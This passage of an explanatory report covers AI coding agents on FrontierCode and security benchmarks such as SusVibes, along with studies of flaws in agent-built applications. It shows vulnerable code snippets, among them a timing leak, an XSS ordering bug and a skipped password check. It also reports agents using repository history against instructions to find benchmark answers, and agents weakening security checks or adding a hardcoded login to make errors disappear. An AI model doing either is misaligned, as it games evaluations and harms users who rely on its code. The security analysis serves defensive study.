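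At launch, Opus 4.8 had the best score on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. But CodingFleet, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 29.3% on the same tasks that month.

In October, Cognition replaced the tasks with harder ones. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 67% more files than those of version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which covers requirements the user did not state but the agent could have inferred. For example, if the user reports a bug and similar code elsewhere has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this version in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos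 5.2*). Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

It would be a mistake to read the rise from 13.4% to 49.1% as five months of progress, because the two scores come from different tasks:

| Version | Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (June) | Diamond, the 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| First (June) | Main, the 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
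| First (June) | Extended, all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 | Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
| 1.1 | Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 (October) | Full benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 (October) | Full benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Opus 4.8 has four different scores, between 13.4% and 51.8%. The 46.5% comes from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), where the table is headed "pass rate", so part of the jump from 34.3% may reflect a different measure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, different models also ran in different harnesses, and Cognition gives a zero to any run it flags for looking up a solution online. The fairest sign of progress is the June comparison on Diamond, where Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8.

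Cognition's own model, SWE-2, placed third of the eight models that the company compared on FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. This makes it less likely that Cognition designed the new tasks to favor its own model. Outsiders still cannot check the grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not learn the answers. Epoch AI, which rates benchmarks, labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

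Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% doesn't show how it compares with a human contributor, because the launch post gives no score for people working under the same rules. People might also score below 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. FrontierCode's standard may be even stricter. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged. Audits of those merged solutions often found overlooked cases, and once a security flaw.

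### What happens after the merge

Maintainers merge most of the pull requests that people submit with an agent's help. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, in which projects accepted 83.8%, far above the acceptance rate in METR's experiment. Some difference is to be expected, because a person chooses what to submit and can have the agent revise it, while METR's agents had one try at problems that somebody else had picked.

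Code that maintainers accept can still have problems. Dipongkor and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly a third of agents' merged pull requests later needed bug fixes or refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). People's code needs repairs too, and the paper gives no matching figure for human pull requests, so this doesn't show whether agents' code needs more work after merging than people's does.

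A study by He and colleagues does have a comparison group, and it covers what happens to whole projects, instead of single patches, after their developers adopt Cursor. Developers who use Cursor's newer features often store its settings in a file in the repository, so the file's date shows roughly when they adopted it. The researchers found 806 such projects on GitHub, most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but had similar activity and numbers of contributors over the preceding six months.

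Their method, *difference in differences*, uses the matched projects to estimate what would have happened without Cursor. Suppose a project has 100 warnings from a code-checking program before it adopts Cursor and 143 afterwards, while its matched projects go from 100 to 110. Without Cursor, the project would presumably have reached 110 too, so the estimated effect is 143 ÷ 110, an increase of 30%.

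He and colleagues also found a 30% increase in warnings from *static analysis*, in which a program reads code without running it and flags likely problems. Code complexity, which grows as code gains more branches and nested conditions, rose by 41%. Both increases lasted. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The researchers also tracked duplicated lines, but an increase in duplication is not among their main findings.

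Some of this happens because projects grow, and more code gives more opportunities for warnings. He et al. addressed this for complexity, which still rose after they accounted for the pace of development. They also found that projects with more warnings and complexity later developed more slowly. Programmers call such a burden *technical debt*, because a shortcut saves time at first but adds work later.

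The matched projects may have differed from the adopters in ways the researchers could not observe, such as a plan to rush out a big release. Many of them probably used other AI tools as well, so the study measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and early 2025, not the difference between AI and no AI. It also cannot distinguish developers who read the agent's code from those who didn't. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, near the end of the study period. Any study that follows code for a year willFall behind in the same way, because developers will have moved on to newer agents by the time it appears.

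The projects themselves were closer to the booking site than one might expect. Half had three contributors or fewer.

### How later runs copy what they find

Suppose that, early on, the physiotherapist asked for a reduced late fee for students. The agent copied the existing 24-hour rule and changed the amount. Later she complained about the client who cancelled on Monday evening, and the agent corrected the rule for ordinary clients. The function now looks like this:

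```python
def cancellation_fee(client, cancelled, appointment):
    if client.is_student:
        if appointment - cancelled >= timedelta(hours=24):
            return 0
        return 10
    if cancelled.date() < appointment.date():
        return 0
    return 20
```

The test for the Monday evening case passes because it uses an ordinary client, but a student who cancels at the same time still pays 10 dollars. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria penalise this kind of oversight.

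Next, the physiotherapist asks for a reduced fee for pensioners. The agent searches the repository for something similar, finds the student discount, and copies its four lines, including the outdated rule. Agents are normally right to follow existing patterns, and Cognition lists respect for a repository's conventions among the things users expect from an agent. But an agent that has only the code to go by can't easily tell a convention from an old mistake, and each copy makes the mistake look more like a convention.

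Duplicated code also makes later repairs less reliable. Suppose an agent changing a rule has a 90% chance of finding and updating each copy of it, independently of the others. The chance of a complete repair is 90% with one copy, 59% (0.9⁵) with five, and 35% with ten. These numbers are invented, and the chances may not be independent in practice, because a good search may find all the copies or miss them all. Still, the risk of an incomplete repair is a reason a maintainer might reject a patch over a few repeated lines that work today.

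A developer who knew the booking site's code might remember that the rule exists in several places. But the physiotherapist has never read the code, and the agent has to search it again in each new session. If she discovers that students pay under a different rule, she may wonder whether she once asked for that. The code shows what the site does but not why, and the conversation that would answer her question may no longer exist.

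Maintainers often reject patches because of things nobody has written down, such as which parts of the program are about to change or which odd-looking line keeps an old bug from returning. FrontierCode's developers needed more than 40 hours per task, partly because they had to write such judgements down as explicit criteria. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, acknowledges that models still struggle to "anticipate long-term consequences of their changes".

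### Whether agents can clean up after themselves

One objection is that agents also make maintenance cheap. A team that never finds time to remove duplicate code or write documentation can have an agent do both overnight. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0 at its "high" effort setting, for nearly the same score as Opus 5.5 reached at $12.82. If code is this cheap to restructure, it may be reasonable to accept some untidy code in exchange for speed and have a better model clean it up next year.

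Agents already do this sort of work. Dipongkor and colleagues started from a collection with 8,469 pull requests by agents, of which 22% were for documentation and 6% for refactoring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration moves a program to a different language, framework or system, so it involves large-scale restructuring. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and the pull requests don't show whether the projects became easier to maintain. In the study by He and colleagues, developers who used Cursor could have asked it to reduce the complexity, but complexity stayed high on average. This counts somewhat against the reply, though the agents of that time were much weaker.

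Refactoring also depends on tests to catch accidental changes in the program's behaviour. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at 44 merged refactorings of Python code in which the agent also changed tests. The projects' existing tests ran an average of 42.9% of the changed lines, and the agents' tests raised this only to 46.6%. The tests would not have caught a mistake in the remaining lines.

The harder problem for the physiotherapist is that cleaning up the code requires knowing what the site is supposed to do. An agent asked to refactor the fee function should preserve its behaviour, so it would keep the separate rule for students in neater code. A more careful agent might notice the discrepancy and ask her which rule she wants, which she could answer without reading any code. But if she asks only for documentation, the agent may well write that students must cancel at least 24 hours ahead,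 and the next agent to work on the site will take that to be her policy.

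## Working code that can be attacked: results on security benchmarks

A student who pays the wrong late fee can complain, so the physiotherapist may eventually learn about the outdated rule. A vulnerability rarely affects honest users, so nobody complains until someone exploits it. Functional tests usually miss vulnerabilities too, because each one checks for correct behavior on a chosen input, while security requires that certain things never happen, whatever an attacker sends.

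### Two flaws that functional tests miss

The web framework Django has a function, `verify_password`, that compares the password someone types with a scrambled, or *hashed*, copy in the database. Hashing is deliberately slow, to slow down anyone trying to guess passwords. If someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django hashes a password anyway, so the reply takes as long as it would for a real user.

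Some real accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners log in through another service. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, had agents rewrite `verify_password`, and one of them handled these accounts roughly like this:

```python
def verify_password(password, stored_hash):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored_hash):
        return False
    return hasher.verify(password, stored_hash)
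```

Returning `False` is correct, since nobody should be able to enter such an account with a password. But the function returns before the slow hashing, so the reply arrives measurably sooner than it does for a username that doesn't exist. An attacker who times the replies to a list of email addresses can identify some that have accounts, then send those people convincing fake messages. For a physiotherapist's clients, even the fact that they have an account is private. The secure version does a dummy calculation before it returns `False`. Both versions pass a functional test, because it checks only that the function returns `False`.

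The second flaw is in html-sanitizer, the library Fable 5.1 partly rebuilt, which cleans up web pages. Websites use such libraries to prevent *cross-site scripting* (XSS), in which an attacker's script gets into a page and runs in the browser of anyone who views it. If clients of the booking site could leave formatted notes, a malicious note could run a script in the physiotherapist's browser while she was logged in.

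The library also *normalises* text, replacing unusual forms of a character with the ordinary one. For example, it replaces the wide angle bracket used in East Asian typography, `＜`, with `<`. An old version did the two jobs in the wrong order:

```python
html = remove_dangerous_tags(html)
html = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", html)
```

An attacker could write `＜script＞` with wide brackets. The first line leaves it alone because the wide brackets make it harmless text, but the second line then normalises it into a working `<script>` tag. Normalising before cleaning prevents this. Ordinary notes come out the same in either order, so a test that uses only ordinary notes passes with both.

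Fable 5.1 put the steps in the right order and also removed invisible control characters, which the official fix does not do. Compagna found that no other combination of model and harness on the leaderboard had solved this task securely. A security test can catch either flaw, but only if its writer has thought of the attack.

### How SusVibes turns old vulnerabilities into tasks

Zhao and colleagues solved that problem by collecting attacks that someone had already thought of. Their benchmark, SusVibes, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. They made each task from a real repair of a vulnerability, in five steps:

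1. They take the change that repaired the flaw, including the tests that the developers added with it. Those become the security tests.
2. They go back to the version just before the repair, which has the flaw but passes the project's functional tests.
3. An agent deletes the whole feature that contains the flaw. It deletes it from the vulnerable version so that no trace of the repair is left behind.
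4. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature, as a user might, without mentioning security.
5. A third agent checks that the request covers everything in the repaired version. If it doesn't, the process returns to the third step and deletes a larger piece of code.

They then run the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail, the vulnerable version must pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version must pass everything. Every task therefore has at least one known solution that works but can be attacked.

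The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution changes 175 lines. The average task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. The tasks cover 79 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

The benchmark's *FuncPass* score is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes the functional tests, and *SecPass* is the share on which it passes both the functional and the security tests. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, with one attempt per task. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest FuncPass, at 57.0%, but its SecPass was only 11.8%, so 79% of its working patches failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest SecPass, at 12.9%. The agents had these scores even with a one-line reminder to follow good security practice, which many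 vibe coders would not think to include.

The flaw is often a missing step in code that otherwise looks complete. In one task, the agent had to rebuild the part of a library that keeps users logged in. Its code read the maximum length of a login session but never compared it with the session's age, so a thief could keep using a stolen login cookie for months.

Among these models, being better at writing working code did not mean writing more secure code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest FuncPass in every harness, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of its patches were secure, compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

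### Scores up to November 2026

The models in that experiment date from 2025. The best source for newer ones is Endor Labs' Agent Security League, a leaderboard of commercial agents tested on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. That version includes the Home Assistant error log task. Endor Labs has an interest in the results because it sells security tools, and it advertises one of them on the leaderboard's page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

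In September, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code reached a FuncPass of 87.2% and a SecPass of 37.4%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. On the same leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.3% and 7.8%.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives the counts behind Fable 5.1's percentages. It produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure. This implies that 179 of the 200 tasks count towards the score, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks with overly strict security tests. The published percentages then give the counts for other combinations:

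| Harness and model (2026) | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (February) | 99 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 152 | 20 | 132 | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 152 | 43 | 109 | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 121 | 36 | 85 | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 147 | 61 | 86 | 59% |
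| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September) | 156 | 67 | 89 | 57% |

Between the first row and the last, the insecure share of working patches fell from 86% to 57%, but the number of insecure working patches rose slightly, from 85 to 89, or from 47.5 to 49.7 per 100 tasks. The share fell because Fable 5.1 produced 57 more working patches than the older combination and 53 more secure ones. The number of patches that didn't work fell from 80 to 23.

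Which figure matters depends on what the user does when the tests fail. A user who drops any feature the agent can't get working would get about as many vulnerabilities per 100 requests from the newer agent as from the older one, because the older agent's failures kept some insecure code out of use. If the user instead keeps asking until the tests pass, roughly 86 of every 100 features from the older agent would be vulnerable, compared with 57 from the newer one, assuming the proportions stayed the same on later attempts. The physiotherapist would probably keep asking, so each feature she adds is less likely to be vulnerable with the newer agent. But if the newer agent also leads her to add twice as many features, her site will have more vulnerabilities in total.

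The second row of the table shows that progress was uneven. Between February and March, agents became much better at writing working code but hardly any better at securing it, so the number of working but insecure patches rose sharply. In April, when the best SecPass on the board was 17.3%, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code". Five months later, the best score had more than doubled.

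Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Each combination attempts each task once, and with 179 tasks the standard error on a score of 37% is about 3.6 percentage points, more than the gap in SecPass between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When Endor Labs repeated the original researchers' run of SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, it got a FuncPass of 55.0%, compared with their 61.0%. Endor Labs also revises its scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had a FuncPass of 70.9% and a SecPass of 23.5% in Compagna (2026), *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, but 67.6% and 20.1% two months later. Fable 5.1's SecPass is now 36.9%, one task fewer than before.

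In November, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that Fable 5.2 matched Fable 5.1 on security, at 72% lower cost and with a median time of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2. Its FuncPass was much lower, but Endor Labs had counted 63 of its solutions as failures because the model had recalled the published fix. The lower score therefore does not show that Fable 5.2 writes worse code.

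Subtracting the two scores gives 28 working but insecure patches per 100 tasks, compared with 50 for Fable 5.1. The 28 may be too low, because the subtraction leaves out any of the 63 removed patches that worked but were insecure.

### The same model in different harnesses

A harness can change a model's security score as much as a new generation of models does. The clearest case is Cursor's 10-point lead over Claude Code when both ran Fable 5. Compagna compared the patches and found 25 tasks that only Cursor's agent had solved securely. On 13 of them, Claude Code's agent had also produced a working patch, but an insecure one. On three other tasks, Claude Code's patch was secure and Cursor's worked but was insecure.

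One of the 13 concerns Wagtail, a website management system that lets editors write help text for form fields. In Claude Code, the model copied the help text into the page unchanged, so an editor could use it to plant a script. In Cursor, the model *escaped* the text first, which makes a browser display any code in it as plain text. Both agents had looked at the same files, but only the one in Cursor had searched for the escaping function. Compagna found that the secure patches were usually more complete than the insecure ones, catching an extra form of malicious input or applying a check in one more place.

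Cursor is not always safer. On the June leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 22 points higher in Cursor than in Codex on FuncPass but less than two points higher on SecPass. Gemini 3 Pro did better in Claude Code than in Cursor on both scores. Endor Labs found that Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time so often in Cursor that the usual ranking of the two harnesses reversed.

In the original SusVibes experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had a SecPass of 11.8% in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, an open-source harness, but 5.9% in Claude Code, partly because it solved fewer tasks there. When Zhao and colleagues looked only at tasks solved in all three harnesses, the average share of secure solutions across models was 23.3% in SWE-agent, 20.1% in OpenHands and 17.4% in Claude Code.

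The first and last rows of the table differ in both model and harness, which also complicates the comparison between them. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 produced working patches for 45.3% of tasks and patches that were both working and secure for 6.1%. Starting from that result instead of the first row, the insecure share of working patches still falls, from 86% to 57%, but the number of working but insecure patches rises by more than it does between the two rows, from 39 to 50 per 100 tasks.

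### Why these are not the rates for ordinary code

Every task in SusVibes is a feature where a human developer made a security mistake. Many ordinary features, such as a new colour for the cancel button, offer little opportunity for one. A SecPass of 37% therefore does not mean that an agent gets security wrong on most of the code it writes.

If, for illustration, one feature in 20 contained a trap like those in SusVibes, and an agent fell into it in 57% of its working patches, about 3% of all its working features would be vulnerable in this way. That rate is far less alarming, but a site with 40 features would still contain about one such vulnerability on average. A real estimate would require knowing how common the traps are, which SusVibes was not designed to measure.

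For the same reason, the benchmark can't show whether agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks where the developers' original version fails the security tests, so the human SecPass is zero. This selection is unfair to people as well as to agents. A proper comparison would have other developers write the same features without knowing about the flaws.

The scores could also be too high. The security tests check for the flaw that the project's developers repaired, and a patch that passes them may have a different flaw.

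A second objection is that some security tests, like the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, accept only one way of repairing the flaw. Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers review the tests for the earlier version's 200 tasks. The engineers judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to details of the original repair, and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. They revised both kinds, and 186 tasks remained.

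This objection explains little of the gap between the two scores. On the original 200 tasks, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.0% for working patches and 10.5% for patches that were also secure, so 83% of its working patches were insecure. On the 186 tasks with revised tests, that share is 79%.

Models' recall of published fixes matters more. Endor Labs leaves recalled solutions out of its leaderboard scores, but for some models it publishes the scores both ways:

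| Model in Claude Code | FuncPass, recall counted | FuncPass, recall removed | SecPass, recall counted | SecPass, recall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 5 is the most secure of the three models if recalled solutions are counted; otherwise Fable 5.1 is. The scores without recalled solutions are lower and probably understate what the models can do on unfamiliar code, since a model that recalled a fix might also have worked it out. Excluding recalled solutions does not restore the older result that most working patches are insecure. Fable 5.1 still fits that result when they are included, with 56% of its working patches insecure, almost the same share as when they are excluded.

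Endor Labs' tasks included the project's history, which gave earlier agents an easier way to find the answers. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used that history on 163 of the 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Zhao and colleagues deleted the history from their tasks.

### Why other benchmarks give different rates

Veracode, which sells security tools as Endor Labs does, reports much higher scores. It gives models short programming tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, with no instruction about security, and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56% in July, almost unchanged from 55% a year earlier. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%.

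*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down the October results by type of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87.4% of the relevant tasks. They avoided *SQL injection*, in which an attacker's input becomes a command to the database, in 83.7%, but cross-site scripting in only 18%. The fourth type is *log injection*, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that models avoided it about 12% of the time in July.

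Vonk attributes nearly all of the October gain to a single type of flaw, which must be log injection, because scores for cryptography and SQL injection barely changed and the score for cross-site scripting rose by only three points. The six-point rise in the average therefore does not mean that models now write more secure code in general.

These differences between flaws explain much of why benchmarks disagree. SQL injection has a standard remedy that works almost everywhere, and models have probably seen it many times. To prevent cross-site scripting, a model has to work out where a piece of text came from and where a page will display it. Today's models would score above 80% on a benchmark made up of database queries, but might score below 20% on one made up of web pages that display user input. Veracode's average depends on how many tasks of each type it includes, and Vonk could not find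 those numbers in Veracode's announcement. Scores also depend on the programming language. In July, models passed about 63% of the Python tasks but only about 30% of the Java ones.

The scores also measure different things. Veracode's pass rate measures only security, while a patch must be both secure and working to count towards SecPass. It is fairer to compare Veracode's 73% with the 43% of Fable 5.1's working patches that are secure. Differences in the tasks probably explain the rest of the gap. SusVibes covers 79 types of flaw, compared with Veracode's four, and many of its traps, like the one in Home Assistant's error log, depend on how the rest of a large repository works.

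Ilya Kabanov tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks from SusVibes, which uses repository tasks, and CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and found a gap similar to Endor Labs'. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were free of the flaw the task was designed to expose. In several cases, a model's planning notes included the right defence but its code did not. Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

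Two academic benchmarks differ from SusVibes in other ways. BaxBench asks a model to write the server side of a web application from scratch, and security experts designed the attacks used to test the result. Because there is no existing code, a model can't miss a rule hidden elsewhere in the repository, but it also can't reuse a safe function that someone has already written. BaxBench covers 13 types of flaw, according to Zhao and colleagues' comparison. SecureVibeBench, which appears there under its earlier name, SecureAgentBench, builds tasks from past vulnerabilities in real repositories, as SusVibes does. But its reference solutions change 42.5 lines on average, compared with 175 for SusVibes, and it covers 11 types of flaw. Because results vary widely by type of flaw, a score on one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of a score on another.

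The security of the existing code also affects the result. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports experiments in which agents added code to either secure or insecure repositories. In 96 tasks that called for a new server application alongside existing ones, insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4%. In C and C++ projects, where agents had to complete code that manages memory, the average gap was 35.4%, although this figure comes from only 20 pairs of tasks.

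When the agents were asked to explain their choices, 76.5% of their explanations cited code elsewhere in the repository that they had followed. In 69.9% of cases, the agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. Such explanations are weak evidence, but the comparison between secure and insecure repositories does not depend on them. On the booking site, the function that serves exercise sheets already lets visitors read files outside the intended folder. If the physiotherapist asks for a way to download invoices, the agent may well copy that function.

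## Flaws in live applications built almost entirely by agents

SusVibes can't measure how many vulnerabilities an agent leaves in an ordinary application that it builds from scratch. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for vulnerabilities in 200 live applications written almost entirely by agents. They confirmed 1,186, nearly six per application, and only 18 applications had none. One healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information. An attacker could also have run commands on its server and taken full control of it.

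### How the researchers found and audited the applications

Because repositories aren't labelled as vibe-coded, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder in the repository, and Lovable, a service that builds websites from a chat, leaves a tag in the web page. The search returned 74,800 repositories. The researchers removed those that were tiny, huge, poorly documented or not really applications, then kept only projects in which an agent had made the first commit and contributed at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. They identified agents' commits by the signatures the tools add.

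This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. The median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and its last commit came about eight days after its first. The researchers found that 984 of the web applications were live online and randomly selected their 200 from those.

Like SWE-chat's measure, the 90% rule doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Deng and colleagues infer from the short bursts of work that few people did much reviewing. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much review took place.

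Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with different security instructions. Another agent tried to trigger each reported flaw on the live site with a harmless request. Two authors then independently checked the remaining reports, and a flaw counted only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and found none that the agents had missed.

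The authors rated 18.5% of the flaws as critical and 47.3% as high, so about two thirds were serious. They sorted them into the ten categories used by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes the standard list of risks to web applications. Three categories account for 60% of the flaws:

| Category | What goes wrong | Flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The site lets people see or change things they have no right to | 339 | 64.0% |
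| Injection | Text from a visitor runs as a command or script, as in SQL injection and cross-site scripting | 199 | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | The site doesn't properly check who a visitor is, or whether a login is still valid | 176 | 51.5% |

About 77% of the access control flaws were in code that runs on the server, which visitors don't see. On the booking site, the agent might hide the menu link to the full client list from ordinary visitors. The site would look protected, but anyone who typed the page's address could open it unless the server also checked who was asking.

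Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line. The 15 applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws each, or 0.85 per thousand lines. The 24 with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per thousand. With about forty files, the booking site is probably near the small end of this range, so a few flaws would be typical.

### Eight causes

Deng and colleagues also used the commit history and any comments the agent had left to study how each flaw got into the code. They identified eight causes, which they grouped into three classes. Memory defects arise when the agent loses track of a security requirement, objective defects when it puts a working feature ahead of security, and knowledge defects when the agent or the user fails to recognise a requirement at all. The severity figure for hallucination is this report's own calculation from their totals.

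| Class | Cause | Flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 50 | 90% |
| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | 174 | 79% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 100 | 77% |
| Knowledge (63.4%) | Hidden security rules | 658 | 58% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 72 | 67% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | 13 | 62% |
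| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 9 | 100% |

*Incomplete change propagation* means that the agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it. In one application, which processed audio and video, the agent added a check so that only people with a valid key could use the service. It applied the check to a new group of routes (a route is an address at which a server accepts requests) but left 11 older ones open. In simplified form:

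```javascript
function requireKey(req, res, next) {
  if (!isValid(req.headers["x-api-key"])) return res.sendStatus(401)
  next()
}

app.use("/api/v1", requireKey, newRoutes)      // needs a key
app.post("/whisper-transcribe", transcribe)    // older, still open
```

The application appeared to work because both the new and old routes worked for customers with a key. A functional test that sends a recording to the old route and checks the transcript would pass. If the test predates keys, it sends no key, so it passes only while the flaw remains. An agent that correctly protected the old route would see the test fail and might conclude that it had broken something.

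With *forgotten obligations*, the agent marks a piece of security work as unfinished and never comes back to it. One application's login code looked roughly like this:

```javascript
app.post("/api/auth/signin", async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findByEmail(req.body.email)
  if (!user) return res.sendStatus(401)
  // TODO: check the password once we store passwords
  req.login(user, () => res.sendStatus(200))
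})
```

The login code ignores the password, so anyone who knows a user's email address can log in as that user. Nothing looks wrong to the owner, because the form asks for a password and she gets in when she types hers. A functional test that signs in with the right email and password would pass. In this simplified version, a test that the site turns away an unknown email address would also pass. Only a test with a real address and a wrong password would fail. Someone who can't program could also find the problem in seconds by searching the code for "TODO".

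In *demo-oriented design*, the agent chooses a method that is good enough to show the application off and then leaves it in place. One application had to store OAuth tokens, which let it act on a user's account at another service. It kept them in the browser, in a storage area that any script on the page can read:

```javascript
function encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text)    // Base64 is enough for a demo
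}

function saveToken(session, token) {
  localStorage.setItem("token_" + session, encrypt(token))
}
```

Base64 represents data using ordinary letters and digits. It turns "knee" into "a25lZQ==", and anyone can turn it back without a key. The application appeared to work because it could save a token, read it back and connect to the other service. A test that encrypts and decrypts a token and compares the result with the original would pass, and so would a test that checks that the stored text differs from the token. Proper encryption in the same place would not help much, because the browser would also need the key. The token belongs on the server, and where to keep it is a decision about the design of the whole application.

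*Function-fix side effects* occur when the agent makes an error message disappear by weakening a security check. In one case, logging in through Supabase, a company that hosts databases and logins, kept producing an error, so the agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. This fixed the visible problem but let anyone who read the code log in. Some of the vibe coders that Chou and colleagues watched sent little except error messages for long stretches, and such prompts can lead to this kind of repair.

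More than half of the flaws came from *hidden security rules*, requirements that the user didn't mention and the agent didn't apply, such as scrambling passwords before storing them or escaping text from outside before displaying it. The booking site's function for serving exercise sheets fits here, since the physiotherapist never asked for it to serve files from only one folder. This broad category must include many mistakes that would look quite different if the researchers could ask whoever made them what happened.

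Agents usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when nothing in the request calls for it, so calling this a "knowledge" defect could mislead. Today's models can explain why passwords need scrambling, and in Vechev's experiments agents often recognised the vulnerability they had just introduced.

In *user-dependent security*, the agent leaves an important step to a user who doesn't know about it. One agent wrote a backup feature that saved the database, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, as files in the project folder. The agent relied on the user to exclude these files when publishing the code, but the user published them on GitHub.

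*Hallucination* was rare. In one application, the agent wrote code to encrypt stored secrets with `createCipherGCM`, a function that does not exist. The call failed every time, but the surrounding code caught the error and carried on without encryption. Deng and colleagues think that agents hallucinate much more often than these 13 cases suggest, because most hallucinations break something visible and get corrected. Testing therefore removes harmless hallucinations more reliably than dangerous ones.

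The nine *insecure instructions* came from users. One user instructed the agent, in the project's CLAUDE.md file, to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the user could safely publish the code. The agent complied. Nine is surely an undercount, because the researchers could see only instructions saved in the repository.

These causes are judgements made after the fact. The two authors who assigned them had good agreement before discussing the cases, but they were working from code and comments. A missing password check with a TODO beside it counts as forgotten, but would probably count as a hidden rule without the comment.

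### Whether people would have done better

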